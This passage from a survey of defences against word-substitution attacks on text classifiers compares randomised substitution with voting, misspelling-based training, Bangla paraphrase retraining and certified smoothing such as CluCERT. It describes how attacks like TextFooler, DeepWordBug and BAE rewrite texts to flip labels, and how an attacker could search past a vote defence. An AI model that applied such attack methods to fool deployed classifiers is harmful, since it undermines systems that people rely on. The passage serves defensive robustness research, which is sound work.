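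During training, the method uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most in each text, leaving out very common words. It replaces each with a random word whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. The chance of picking a word is proportional to 1 minus its similarity, which favours less similar words because attacks tend to use them. The classifier then trains on both the original and the altered text. Training this way took 5.5 hours on AG News and 9 on Yelp.

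To classify a new text, the defence makes eight copies of it and randomly replaces 40% of the words in each, again leaving very common words unchanged. It adds up the trained classifier's scores for each class across the copies and chooses the class with the highest total.

| BERT classifier | Ordinary accuracy, AG News | TextFooler success, AG News | Ordinary accuracy, Yelp | TextFooler success, Yelp |
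|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Random substitutions in training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Substitutions and vote | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| Vote without the training | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

The full defence lowers accuracy on unattacked texts by less than one point. Without the training step, the vote lowers it by almost seven points on AG News, because the classifier hasn't been trained on texts with so many replaced words.

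Hauser and colleagues got the figures below 5% by letting TextFooler attack the classifier without the vote, then applying the vote to the rewrites that had succeeded. A real attacker would query the whole system and search for rewrites that also survive the vote, so the figures don't show how well the complete system would resist an attack. Hauser and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult, because random replacements would make it harder to find the right words to change, but they didn't test it.

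The vote may work mainly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, leaving a rewrite that is only just misclassified. A random change to the text can then restore the correct label. Hauser and colleagues masked 5% of the words instead, which corrected about 60% of the successful attacks. An attacker who expected a vote could keep searching until the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence.

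The training step does not have this problem, because TextFooler attacked the retrained classifier directly. Retraining also helped against a stricter version of the attack, which required a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.90. The attack's success rate fell from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp.

A text with 40% of its important words replaced at random is rarely a faithful paraphrase, and Hauser and colleagues concede that one can question whether it is still a valid input. Ordinary accuracy still held up, probably because the labels remained correct for most of the altered texts.

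### Training on misspellings

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether unrealistic examples that are quick to generate can replace realistic ones that are slower to generate. Their unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, alters characters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". It took 0.15 seconds per text, compared with 0.7 for TextFooler. They trained DistilBERT for one round on ordinary texts and four on the output of one of the attacks. The table shows its accuracy under TextFooler.

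| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweets, offensive or not | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings helped a little, but much less than training on word swaps, and extending it to 20 rounds didn't close the gap. Training on TextFooler also improved accuracy under PWWS by 13 to 27 points, so the benefit wasn't limited to one attack's choice of synonyms. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by about three points for film reviews and tweets but didn't fall for news.

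Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that misspellings cover too small a range of the classifier's errors. In the classifier's internal representation, TextFooler's rewrites of positive film reviews were 72% more spread out than the misspelled versions.

One study calls TextFooler and PWWS realistic because synonym attacks are supposed to satisfy the four requirements of Morris and colleagues. Its check was to correct the rewrites with LanguageTool, which removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successes and 7.3% of TextFooler's. But LanguageTool doesn't test meaning, which TextFooler often changes. The experiment therefore shows that misspellings are a poor substitute for word swaps in training, but not whether training on either would protect a classifier against faithful paraphrases.

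### Paraphrases and back-translations in Bangla

*destroR* comes closer to testing paraphrases. It reports on five pretrained models, each trained on four collections of Bangla texts labelled by sentiment. The researchers retrained the models on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on the combined output of all their attacks. The table gives the average success rate of each attack after retraining.

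| Attack | Retrained on paraphrases | Retrained on back-translations | Retrained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all attacks gave the lowest attack success rates, but the differences are small, and the researchers used only one random seed. Training on paraphrases didn't give the best protection against paraphrases. The choice of model mattered more. BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against the most robust model and 64.2% against the least robust.

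The table also doesn't show how much retraining helped, because the researchers hadn't yet attacked the original models under the same conditions. In a separate test on one undefended BanglaBERT model, paraphrases succeeded about 13% of the time and back-translations 14% to 18%. These rates are no higher than those after retraining, though the models and texts differ.

No human readers checked the rewrites. The only check that they preserved meaning was a minimum embedding similarity of 0.7, which the researchers say can be too low for very short texts. They also point out a paraphrase that fooled the classifier but changed the meaning of the original. Retraining on such examples could teach the models wrong labels.

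### What a certified defence guarantees

A classifier that survives a particular attack may still fail against a better search. A certified defence instead proves that no rewrite in a defined set can change the classifier's answer. For word substitution, the defender fixes a list of synonyms S(w) for each word w, and the certificate for a text x states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that keeps each word w or replaces it with a word from S(w),

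where f is the classifier. For the earlier sentence about lunch in a cafe, this would cover all 1,296 versions. The guarantee is only as good as the list. It doesn't apply if the attacker uses a synonym that isn't on it or restructures the sentence, and Bouri and colleagues consider it often unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. A list that is too broad causes the opposite problem: if it gives "bad" as a synonym for "good", the classifier has to treat them alike to earn the certificate.

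Some published figures for certified robustness come from testing against an attack, not from a proof. Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo. This means that, of 1,000 texts the network had classified correctly, it still classified 90.7% correctly under one attack. The network classified 63.3% of ordinary texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack is about 57%.

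For large language models, researchers use randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer. Suppose each copy keeps s of a text's n words and hides the rest, and the attacker changes d words. The attack can affect only copies that keep a changed word, and their share is

1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, of which each copy keeps three, changing one word affects 30% of the copies and changing two affects 53%. An answer that wins 85% of the copies is therefore safe against one changed word, but not against two.

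*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 copies per text and a 95% confidence level. It certified the model's answers against an average of 1.58 changed words in film-review sentences and 3.51 in AG News items. These figures apply to texts that a language model had first cut down to their most important words.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a copy looks the same whether or not the attacker changed the hidden words, but the method replaces those words with their synonyms. An older method that leaves them masked avoids this problem, and it reached 1.24 and 2.78 words in the same tests.

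Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) estimates that it requires about 2,000 runs of the model per input, and proposes an approximation that needs only one run for the certification step.

When the hidden words stay masked, the certificate covers any replacement of up to d words, including those that reverse the meaning. It therefore doesn't depend on a synonym list. A classifier certified against one changed word in "a good film" must assign the same label to "a bad film".
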